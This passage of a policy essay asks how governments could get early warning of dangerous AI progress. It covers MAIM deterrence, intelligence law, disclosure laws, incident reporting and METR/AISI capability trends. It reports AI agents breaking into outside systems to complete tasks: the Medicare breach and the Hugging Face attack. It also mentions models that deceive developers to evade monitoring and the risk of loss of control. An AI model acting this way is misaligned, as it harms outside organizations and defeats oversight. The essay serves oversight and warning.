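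This evidence better supports the claim that Beijing could direct its firms than the claim that it has merged their frontier research. It also suggests that the same decision might be harder to detect in China than in the United States. An American takeover would probably need contested legal powers and might end up in court, while a Chinese one could begin with instructions to firms that already have to cooperate. Analysts who expect China to follow the American steps might repeat Israel's mistake of 1973, when it watched for a bombing campaign that Egypt had dropped from its plan.

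### Deterring a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* would have states deter bids for sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control could dominate every rival. Its rivals could not rely on its promises of restraint, so they would disable its project before it succeeded, and a government that foresaw this would have less reason to try. The authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can answer an attack with a devastating one.

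The analogy is loose, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM has to come before the feared event. A state therefore has to recognize a threatening project while it is unfinished, which is a problem of strategic warning. Its options escalate from espionage to cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. It also has to distinguish threatening projects from data centers that only run consumer services, or it might attack a country that was doing nothing unusual.

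The main example of a threatening project in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. The paper warns that a developer could use it to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. The recursion could also end in loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its authorized limits and its operators can no longer stop or reverse what it does.

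Arnold doubts that states could observe any of this reliably. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. By his account, it spent considerably less than American developers spent on comparable systems. Senior officials from two American administrations said the model had surprised them. This is a real case of technological surprise, the discovery that a rival has a capability others thought absent or years away. It is weaker evidence that intelligence agencies missed something, since officials can ignore a warning and later say they were surprised. It also doesn't show that spies would miss a bid for dominance, because DeepSeek had not made one and released its model openly.

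He also objects that a breakthrough might come faster than a rival could detect it and respond, and that at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites. Spying on them could itself raise tensions, he argues, because the same access would let a rival steal the research. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false information understating its progress.

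Arnold's greatest worry is that uncertainty would push states to attack too early. Suppose a government believes that missing a real bid would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project. To minimize expected loss, it should attack once it thinks a bid is more than 10 percent likely. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit harmless projects. Its rival can do the same calculation and might decide to strike first. These figures are invented, and a real government could try milder options before attacking, but better evidence would still matter a great deal.

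In the essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts the proposal's account of the strategic situation but considers its red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage, unclear and impossible to monitor. He also argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a policy, since states might attack one another's projects even if nobody had proposed it, but it does not help an intelligence agency detect a bid for superintelligence. They also say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. But if a recursion took a year and a rival needed nine months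 to detect it and persuade its leaders to act, the warning time would be three months. A defender of the proposal, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, adds that thousands of AI systems doing research would be discernible. Spies would still have to distinguish full automation from the heavy use of AI that is already normal in these companies.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think states need a precise threshold in advance. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is an argument about deterrence, which can work if a rival is unsure where the threshold is. It is less useful for warning, because analysts need to know what they are looking for.

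They also suggest a way to make a rival reveal its intentions. States could demand transparency and, if refused, respond with limited but escalating interference. A rival that ignored the demands and protected its project against sabotage would, they argue, give "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. I&W analysts mostly waited for signs to appear, whereas this procedure would produce some. However, a company or government might protect its models simply to prevent theft. IFP recommends common security standards for protecting American model weights, partly to reduce the risks of fast AI progress. Refusing inspectors reveals more about a rival's intentions than improving security does, though states refuse inspectors for many reasons.

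*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy alongside cooperation, especially if substantive evidence shows that a rival's decisive advantage is imminent, but it also warns of military escalation. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A secretive, well-protected project would therefore call for the strongest evidence, even though it would be the hardest to observe.

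### Collecting on foreign programs

IFP proposes something close to a Cold War warning effort aimed at Chinese AI. It wants American intelligence agencies to collect information on regulators, lab executives, leading researchers, computer systems and semiconductor companies. Staff from several agencies would work in one place as a joint organization, much as they did at the National Indications Center. Its analysts would have access to all the raw reports from intercepted communications and human sources. IFP says this would allow "indications and warning analysis" of when Chinese AI development poses imminent risks.

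A second proposal is to find large foreign concentrations of computing power and learn how their owners use them. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images with human sources, intercepts and records of chip sales, as they already do when tracking nuclear material. IFP wants this partly for future agreements, because a country could honor a limit at its declared data centers while breaking it at a hidden one. The analyst's task is easier for that purpose, because an undeclared data center would violate an agreement that required full declaration, whatever its owner intended.

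These proposals would improve collection, but they leave open what an "imminent" risk from AI would look like. Better access could help a great deal with the state-project case, where a source inside a laboratory might report an order to merge or a transfer of chips. It would help less if the researchers did not know what their next model could do. The Federation of American Scientists suggests defining signposts by what AI systems can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods. Analysts could watch for these whether or not anyone had made a hostile decision.

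### Which dangers follow from a decision

A state's secret bid for dominance and the theft of a model both follow from hostile decisions, so indications and warning can apply to them in roughly its original form. It fits the bid better because a bid needs more preparation. A terrorist attack that uses AI also follows from a hostile decision, but the attacker makes that decision, and the developer may have known nothing about it.

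The danger from published weights depends on two decisions. A company releases a model for ordinary reasons, and someone else may later choose to misuse it. Analysts might foresee the release without knowing who might misuse the model. Handing research to AI systems is also deliberate, but if the developers then lost control of those systems, no person would have chosen that outcome. This leaves open whether the AI system itself could count as the hostile party.

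Some dangers arise without anyone deciding to cause them. A model may turn out to have an ability that its developers did not intend or expect. Powerful capabilities may also spread as many companies catch up with the leaders, without any of them intending it. Because there is no plan for spies to discover, warning of these dangers has to come from measuring the systems and forecasting their progress.

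## Watching companies instead of a foreign army

A few American companies hold evidence needed to measure AI systems and forecast their progress. A Cold War warning staff would have wanted intercepted messages and a source in the laboratory. American law largely forbids US intelligence agencies to use such methods on American companies, so the government must rely mostly on what the companies disclose.

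### What American agencies may collect

The main rules for collecting intelligence on companies are in *Executive Order 12333*, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended. An intelligence agency may collect information about a "United States person" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers any corporation incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore US persons, and the American subsidiary of a private Chinese company would be one too.

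The procedures can let agencies gather public information and whatever a company agrees to share. They also allow counterintelligence, so the FBI could investigate a Chinese attempt to steal a model from Anthropic. But agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. If a technique would need a warrant in a criminal case, the attorney general must first find probable cause that its target is a foreign power or the agent of one. An agency normally may not place someone in an American organization without telling the organization's officials. The order allows satellite and other overhead reconnaissance "not directed at specific United States persons," which seems to permit a general survey of data centers more readily than a close study of one company's.

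The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires a court order for electronic surveillance inside the United States. Agencies have more freedom abroad. According to a 2013 National Security Agency factsheet quoted by The Intercept (2014), the agency conducts most of its interception under Executive Order 12333 alone, and FISA covers only a subset.

An American warning staff could therefore intercept messages to learn how far a laboratory in Beijing had got, but would have to ask a laboratory in San Francisco. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, accepts this division, proposing secret collection on Chinese developers but disclosure laws and openly placed government staff for American ones. A president could rewrite the executive order, but only Congress can change FISA, and the Constitution would still forbid unreasonable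 searches. Police and regulators can demand records from a company they suspect of breaking the law, though they usually start after something has gone wrong.

### What companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a disclosure law for frontier AI that has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses the same thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York, like California, will collect regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

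The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will, so the notice could arrive before training ends. This notice is the closest thing in these laws to an early indicator, although it shows only that a large model is coming.

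Governments also learn from voluntary arrangements and from employees.

| Channel | What it can reveal | How soon | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | Serious harm, and some deception by a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Most break-ins that injure no one |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | The company's own view of catastrophic risk from its internal models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The full test results |
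| RAISE Act incident reports, from 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | Anything the company has not noticed |
| EU AI Act | Large models and serious incidents | Two weeks for a large model; "without undue delay" for an incident | Possibly models that stay inside a company |
| Testing agreements | What a new model can do | Usually shortly before release | Models that the company does not submit |
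| Embedded evaluators, pledged in September 2026 | Unreleased models and accidents in training | Possibly the same day | Whatever their terms of access exclude |
| Whistleblowers | Problems that managers have hidden or missed | At any time | The wider picture, which one employee may not see |

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

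An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that amendments to SB 53 had limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. This spares companies and officials a great deal of paperwork, but it seriously weakens warning, because an incident that hurts nobody may be the best evidence that a worse one could follow. The law did not cover the July 2026 hack in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

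The internal-use summaries have no such harm requirement, but they may be out of date. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. At that rate, capabilities would grow by about half between quarterly summaries. The summaries also come from the companies themselves. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 gives the public a statement of companies' intentions without verifying that they carry them out. Illinois will begin requiring independent audits in 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

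The AI Incident Reporting Act, a pending federal bill introduced in June 2026, comes closer to an indicator list. It would require companies to report an internal model that could, unprompted, automate AI research or materially speed it up, even if the model had harmed nobody.

### Evaluators and employees

Testing agreements can let officials learn what a model can do before the public gets it. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. But the agreements are voluntary, and a test just before release comes late if the company has already used the model internally for months.

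In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This could be a large improvement, since an evaluator on site might see a training accident on the day it happened. Much depends on the terms, because an evaluator who needs the company's permission to speak to officials is useful to the company but may never warn a government. Fist and colleagues also propose that CAISI place its own staff in the companies, on a budget of at least $84 million a year.

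Employees already have access to the companies' work, and one of them may be the first to notice that something is wrong. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Officials who receive a report then have to decide whether to believe one person over many colleagues, as they did with Grabo's dissenting analysts.

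### How a breach took 83 days to report

An accident in Australia shows where time can be lost. OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model found a way to run commands on a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patients' records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

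Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI found it during a review of past training and testing that it began after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. In Australian time, that was 83 days after the breach. (Counting from the American date gives 84.)

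Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and at least 29 more passed before it told the Australians. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have helped, because New York's was not yet in force, nobody had been hurt, and both laws direct reports to state officials, who would have had to pass them on to Canberra. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the email. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 15 August, still 57 days after the breach.

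The email then went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Grabo's rule that a warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker also applies to accident reports.

The government had no better source. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an investigation into why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the intrusion might never have come to light without the email. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.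 The order-of-battle specialists of 1968 had much the same reason for waiting until they could name each Soviet division. Kwon now thinks it is better "to inform even with partial information."

The email came too late to warn Medicare. But the June breach was also evidence that OpenAI's agents would break into outside systems to complete a task. If the company had noticed the breach within days, it would have had that evidence before the July attack on Hugging Face and might have prevented that attack.

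OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon told the hearing that this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. The long delay in June therefore seems to have had more to do with how closely OpenAI was watching its models than with anything inherent in AI.

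### What companies gain from their statements

To attract investors, customers and recruits, a company may exaggerate how powerful its models are. It may also play down the models' dangers, because regulators may respond to them with delays and fines.

Before attacking Israel in 1973, Egypt tried to hide its preparations behind a single false story about an exercise. An AI company usually has no comparable plan to hide, and its executives and researchers do not all tell the same story, so its account is more likely to be slanted than invented. Analysts have to correct for slant in both directions, because a boast about automated research can cause a false alarm and a reassuring risk report can conceal a real problem.

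It can be hard to tell whether a company's account is slanted or differs from other evidence for honest reasons. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line for AI capabilities, IFP reports, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Anthropic benefits from seeming to be ahead, but it and Epoch may also have measured different things. In its email of 10 September about the Medicare breach, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but later that month it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Its review may have found more in between, but an official who relied on the email would still have underestimated the breach.

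SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, so it will probably deter lies more than sincere optimism.

Analysts can partly allow for a company's incentives by asking how often it would say the same thing if it were untrue. Suppose a company reports "no serious danger" in 95 percent of cases where there is none and 60 percent of cases where there is, and admits to a danger in the rest. An official who thought danger 10 percent likely should still think it about 7 percent likely after reading a report of no serious danger. An admission is eight times as likely when a danger exists (40 percent) as when none does (5 percent), so it would raise the official's estimate from 10 percent to about 47 percent.

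These figures are invented, and real admissions can also be self-serving. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is advertising how powerful the model is. Admissions deserve more weight when they hurt the company, as when it postpones a profitable product or tells its victims what it has done. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents, which does little to promote the company.

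### Chips, power and hiring

Spending, chips, electricity and hiring are AI development's closest equivalents to military mobilization, and outsiders can track them without spying. But like the chip orders in the earlier example, they are weak evidence of danger when every leading company is expanding for profit.

Totals also don't show what the resources are for, and some of the work may be meant to reduce danger. In October 2026 OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search its records for incidents like the Medicare breach. Kwon said the share of its computing power used for alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, had risen substantially to a "low double-digit percentage." An outsider counting chips could not have distinguished this work from an attempt to build a stronger model. Hiring is similarly ambiguous, because a company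 might recruit skilled hackers to train its models or to protect its own network.

The same problem would arise if companies agreed to slow down. Under IFP's version of "pacing," they would move chips and researchers from the riskiest automated research to safety work and services for customers, so their electricity use and payrolls might not change.

Analysts would learn more from a shift within the total. Suppose companies abruptly move a large block of chips from paying customers to internal research in 30 percent of the periods that lead to a dangerous advance and 5 percent of those that do not. The move is then six times as likely before a dangerous advance, so seeing it would raise an estimated 2 percent probability of one to about 11 percent. Managers know how they divide their chips, but outsiders mostly have to guess. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about their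 progress in automating research, but they would keep this voluntary and limit legally required public disclosure to information about managing risk. This protects commercial secrets, but a company could withhold the figures just when they became alarming.

A company's total computing power is still useful for deciding whether to watch it, since a company with very little is unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch. This test needs some caution, though, because DeepSeek succeeded in 2025 with less money than its American rivals.

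### Better evidence than the Soviet army gave

Even so, cooperative companies can supply better evidence than any Cold War target did. In 1968 American analysts relied partly on travelers' reports to follow the Soviet buildup around Czechoslovakia. OpenAI's records cover billions of training and test runs. Almost two months after the Medicare breach, the company could still find the one run responsible and work out which files the agent had taken. Evaluators can also run a model again under different conditions, which analysts could not do with the Soviet buildup.

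Some companies ask for more scrutiny. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, so that developers catch attempts to get past other organizations' security. OpenAI is also checking its tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

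This is a good argument for basing warning on what companies disclose, at least for American companies. But a government has to trust that a company has searched its records properly. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. That is reassuring only if the search would have found such a breach, and outsiders cannot judge that without seeing how Anthropic searched. A Chinese developer that kept its best model in China would have little reason to report to any of these governments.

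Routine reporting could also supply the stable baseline that the Cold War method requires. If every large developer answered the same questions each month about its internal models and chip use, a sudden change or a missing answer would stand out. SB 53 does not provide this baseline because it lets each company set its own schedule and write its own summary, so a difference between two reports may reflect only a change in who wrote them.

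## Warning when progress is gradual and partly public

Even if every company reported the same measures each month, officials would still have to decide what counts as a departure from normal. Unlike a peacetime army, frontier AI keeps advancing, and only its rate of growth is steady. Companies often release a model that beats the previous best, so officials would soon ignore an analyst who sounded an alarm at every record.

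When progress is steady, analysts can extend the trend to estimate when models will reach a given ability. They can also watch for departures from the trend, such as a model much better than the trend implied. Grabo's method was mostly a search for departures. Detecting them requires more precise measurement than forecasting does, because an analyst has to know whether a particular model is on the trend or above it.

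### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed rating a model by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

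METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid professionals to do most of them and timed the work. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^slope

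If a task is as long as the horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or a 50 percent chance. The slope determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. A task of 1.2 hours is a tenth as long as the horizon, and 10 to the power of 0.6 is about 4. The odds are then about 4 to 1, so the model should succeed about 80 percent of the time.

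The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has compared this trend with its own results. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, METR's data imply that horizons have doubled about every four months since late 2024, a rate of eightfold growth per year.

The trend is clearer than any one model's position on it. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is about 11 months of progress at four months per doubling. If the trend predicted a horizon of 15 hours and the true figure was 45, the model would be six months ahead of schedule. Both figures fall inside the interval, so METR could not have distinguished that model from one on the trend.

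The interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. None takes a person more than 30 hours, so when a model solves nearly all the long ones, METR can estimate a lower limit on its ability but not an upper one. A few tasks can also change the result a lot. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks that anyone can look up. When METR altered the data as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours despite the better performance, because the fitted curve became steeper. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*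 has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress could be accelerating even if the doubling time stays constant.

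Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so there is no sound basis for calling a new model a leap or a small step. This is a serious problem for claims about AI progress in general, but it matters less for a particular danger, because a government can ask whether a model can break into a certain kind of network without placing the answer on a scale.

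### Two models above the trend

AISI did detect a departure, using a narrower set of tasks that measure how well models find and exploit security weaknesses. It calculates the horizon at 80 percent reliability and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In May it reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

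AISI's tasks were nearly too easy as well. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. This left uncertainty mostly about how far above the trend the new models were. An analyst can still detect a departure from the trend if the minimum estimate is above it. METR's minimum for Mythos Preview was lower than its central estimate for Opus 4.6, so it could not show whether Mythos Preview had departed from the trend.

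A government that followed only a broad index of capabilities might also have missed the jump in hacking. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on one such index. He also objects that METR's 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that its tasks would leave plenty of headroom at 80 percent. That may be true of METR's tasks, but AISI used 80 percent and still nearly ran out of headroom.

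In May, AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. By December it called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A firmer answer therefore took about seven months, longer than the doubling time AISI had estimated in February.

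Meanwhile, AISI's estimate of the normal rate of progress had risen from a doubling every 8 months in November (2.8 times a year) to a doubling every 4.7 months in February (5.9 times a year). A model that had improved 5.9 times in a year would have been twice as good as the November trend predicted, but unremarkable by the February trend. Analysts who refit the trend after every surprise will eventually stop seeing even rapid progress as surprising. A simple protection is to keep the old forecasts and compare new models with them, as AISI did in May.

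### Small steps and late forecasts

If horizons double every four months, they grow about 19 percent a month. Few users would notice a change of that size, and frequent releases make it hard to see how the changes add up. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI and others had released so many models in between that many commentators found GPT-5 underwhelming, and some declared that AI was hitting a wall. Egypt's repeated military exercises similarly dulled Israeli attention before the 1973 war, although Egypt did this deliberately.

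Specialists have also been slow to recognize progress in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a large survey that asked when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the dates are not very reliable. But forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier, which suggests that forecasters had underestimated progress and were correcting their estimates.

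Narrower forecasts have also failed quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at the time horizon of models that don't first write out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, seems to have reached about 30 minutes already.

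In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Other forecasts have overestimated progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far less capable at real work than METR's curve implies. He finds that the 80 percent reliability time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of that curve would predict.

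Naam and the people alarmed by METR's results could both be right. Companies can train models intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and judgment is harder to train. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Analysts should therefore choose a trend measured on tasks that resemble the danger. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, so results on checkable tasks are probably a better guide to hacking than to the automation of research.

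### What DeepSeek published

Anyone can test a released model, and some companies explain how they built theirs. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is a good test of how much this openness helps, because the company had disclosed a great deal before most people paid attention.

On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On 26 December it released another model, V3, along with the weights and a technical report. According to the report, training V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that came to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published its R1 model, with results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. The accompanying paper explained how DeepSeek had taught its models to reason, largely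 by rewarding correct answers.

Specialists noticed the small budget of DeepSeek's V3 immediately. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, remarked on it publicly the day the model came out. But it was not until 27 January, 32 days later, that Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for a single day.

DeepSeek had announced little that day to explain the fall. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's American download chart, which brought the company to the attention of people who don't read technical reports. Many of them took $5.6 million to be the full cost of catching up with American laboratories, although DeepSeek had stated in its report what the figure excluded. Investors also had to work out whether cheaper models would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips or increase it by making AI more widely affordable. They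 could not learn that from the papers, so some of the surprise was about what the facts implied and how other investors would react.

V3 may also not have been an anomaly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that it was an expected point on a curve of falling costs. He thought the new part was that a Chinese company had got there first. Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, but his argument is plausible. If he was right, analysts could have forecast a model like V3 without knowing who would build it.

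Because DeepSeek published its work, attentive readers could learn of its progress about a month before the market reacted. They had much less notice of the models themselves, since the papers described systems that already existed. Only the November preview pointed clearly to something still to come. A company that wanted to conceal its progress would have published none of this.

American companies are less open about their unreleased models, and this can distort the trend that outsiders see. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw results from three internal models more capable than any the public could use. Those results made it hard to argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Zvi writes that one could still argue this from the public models alone. An analyst relying on public releases would have taken longer to conclude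 that the pace had changed, or might never have done so.

### Agreed thresholds

One reply to these difficulties is that governments could decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous and use the trend to estimate when models will have them, so they would not need to find anomalies. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should reassess their plans when AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own.

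Suppose we set that threshold at 160 hours, or four working weeks, and start from METR's interval for Mythos Preview. If the true horizon was 55 hours, models would need about 1.5 more doublings, which would take six months. If it was 8.5 hours, they would need 4.2 doublings, or 17 months. The interval gives a useful forecast, even though it is too wide to reveal a jump. A government that needs nine months to prepare should start at once, because the threshold could be six months away.

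This calculation assumes that the trend continues. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same threshold would be about three to eight months away. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone thought to list.

A threshold has to specify the test as well as the score. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber horizon at 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found, that difference equals about ten months of progress. If a threshold doesn't specify the token budget, a company could stay below it for most of a year by testing its models with the smaller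 one.

Anthropic's experience shows how a threshold can fail to settle an argument. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. In November, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which put the threshold near the middle of the range.

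Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Whether it has may depend on whether one counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace has doubled, AI alone accounts for a 1.8-fold speedup, just short of the threshold.

Outsiders could not easily check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic was entitled to redact confidential information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details might help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgment. METR's shorter tests offer less assurance. METR (2026) noted that its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was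 not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Governments should probably set the thresholds that matter for public safety, because they know how long their own preparations take and would have to answer for acting too early or too late. They would need technical advice from the companies, but a company that sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it has too much reason to wait. Evaluators outside the companies should run the tests, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, with access to internal models. Writing the threshold down before anyone sees the results would make it harder to change afterwards.

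### When models pass every test

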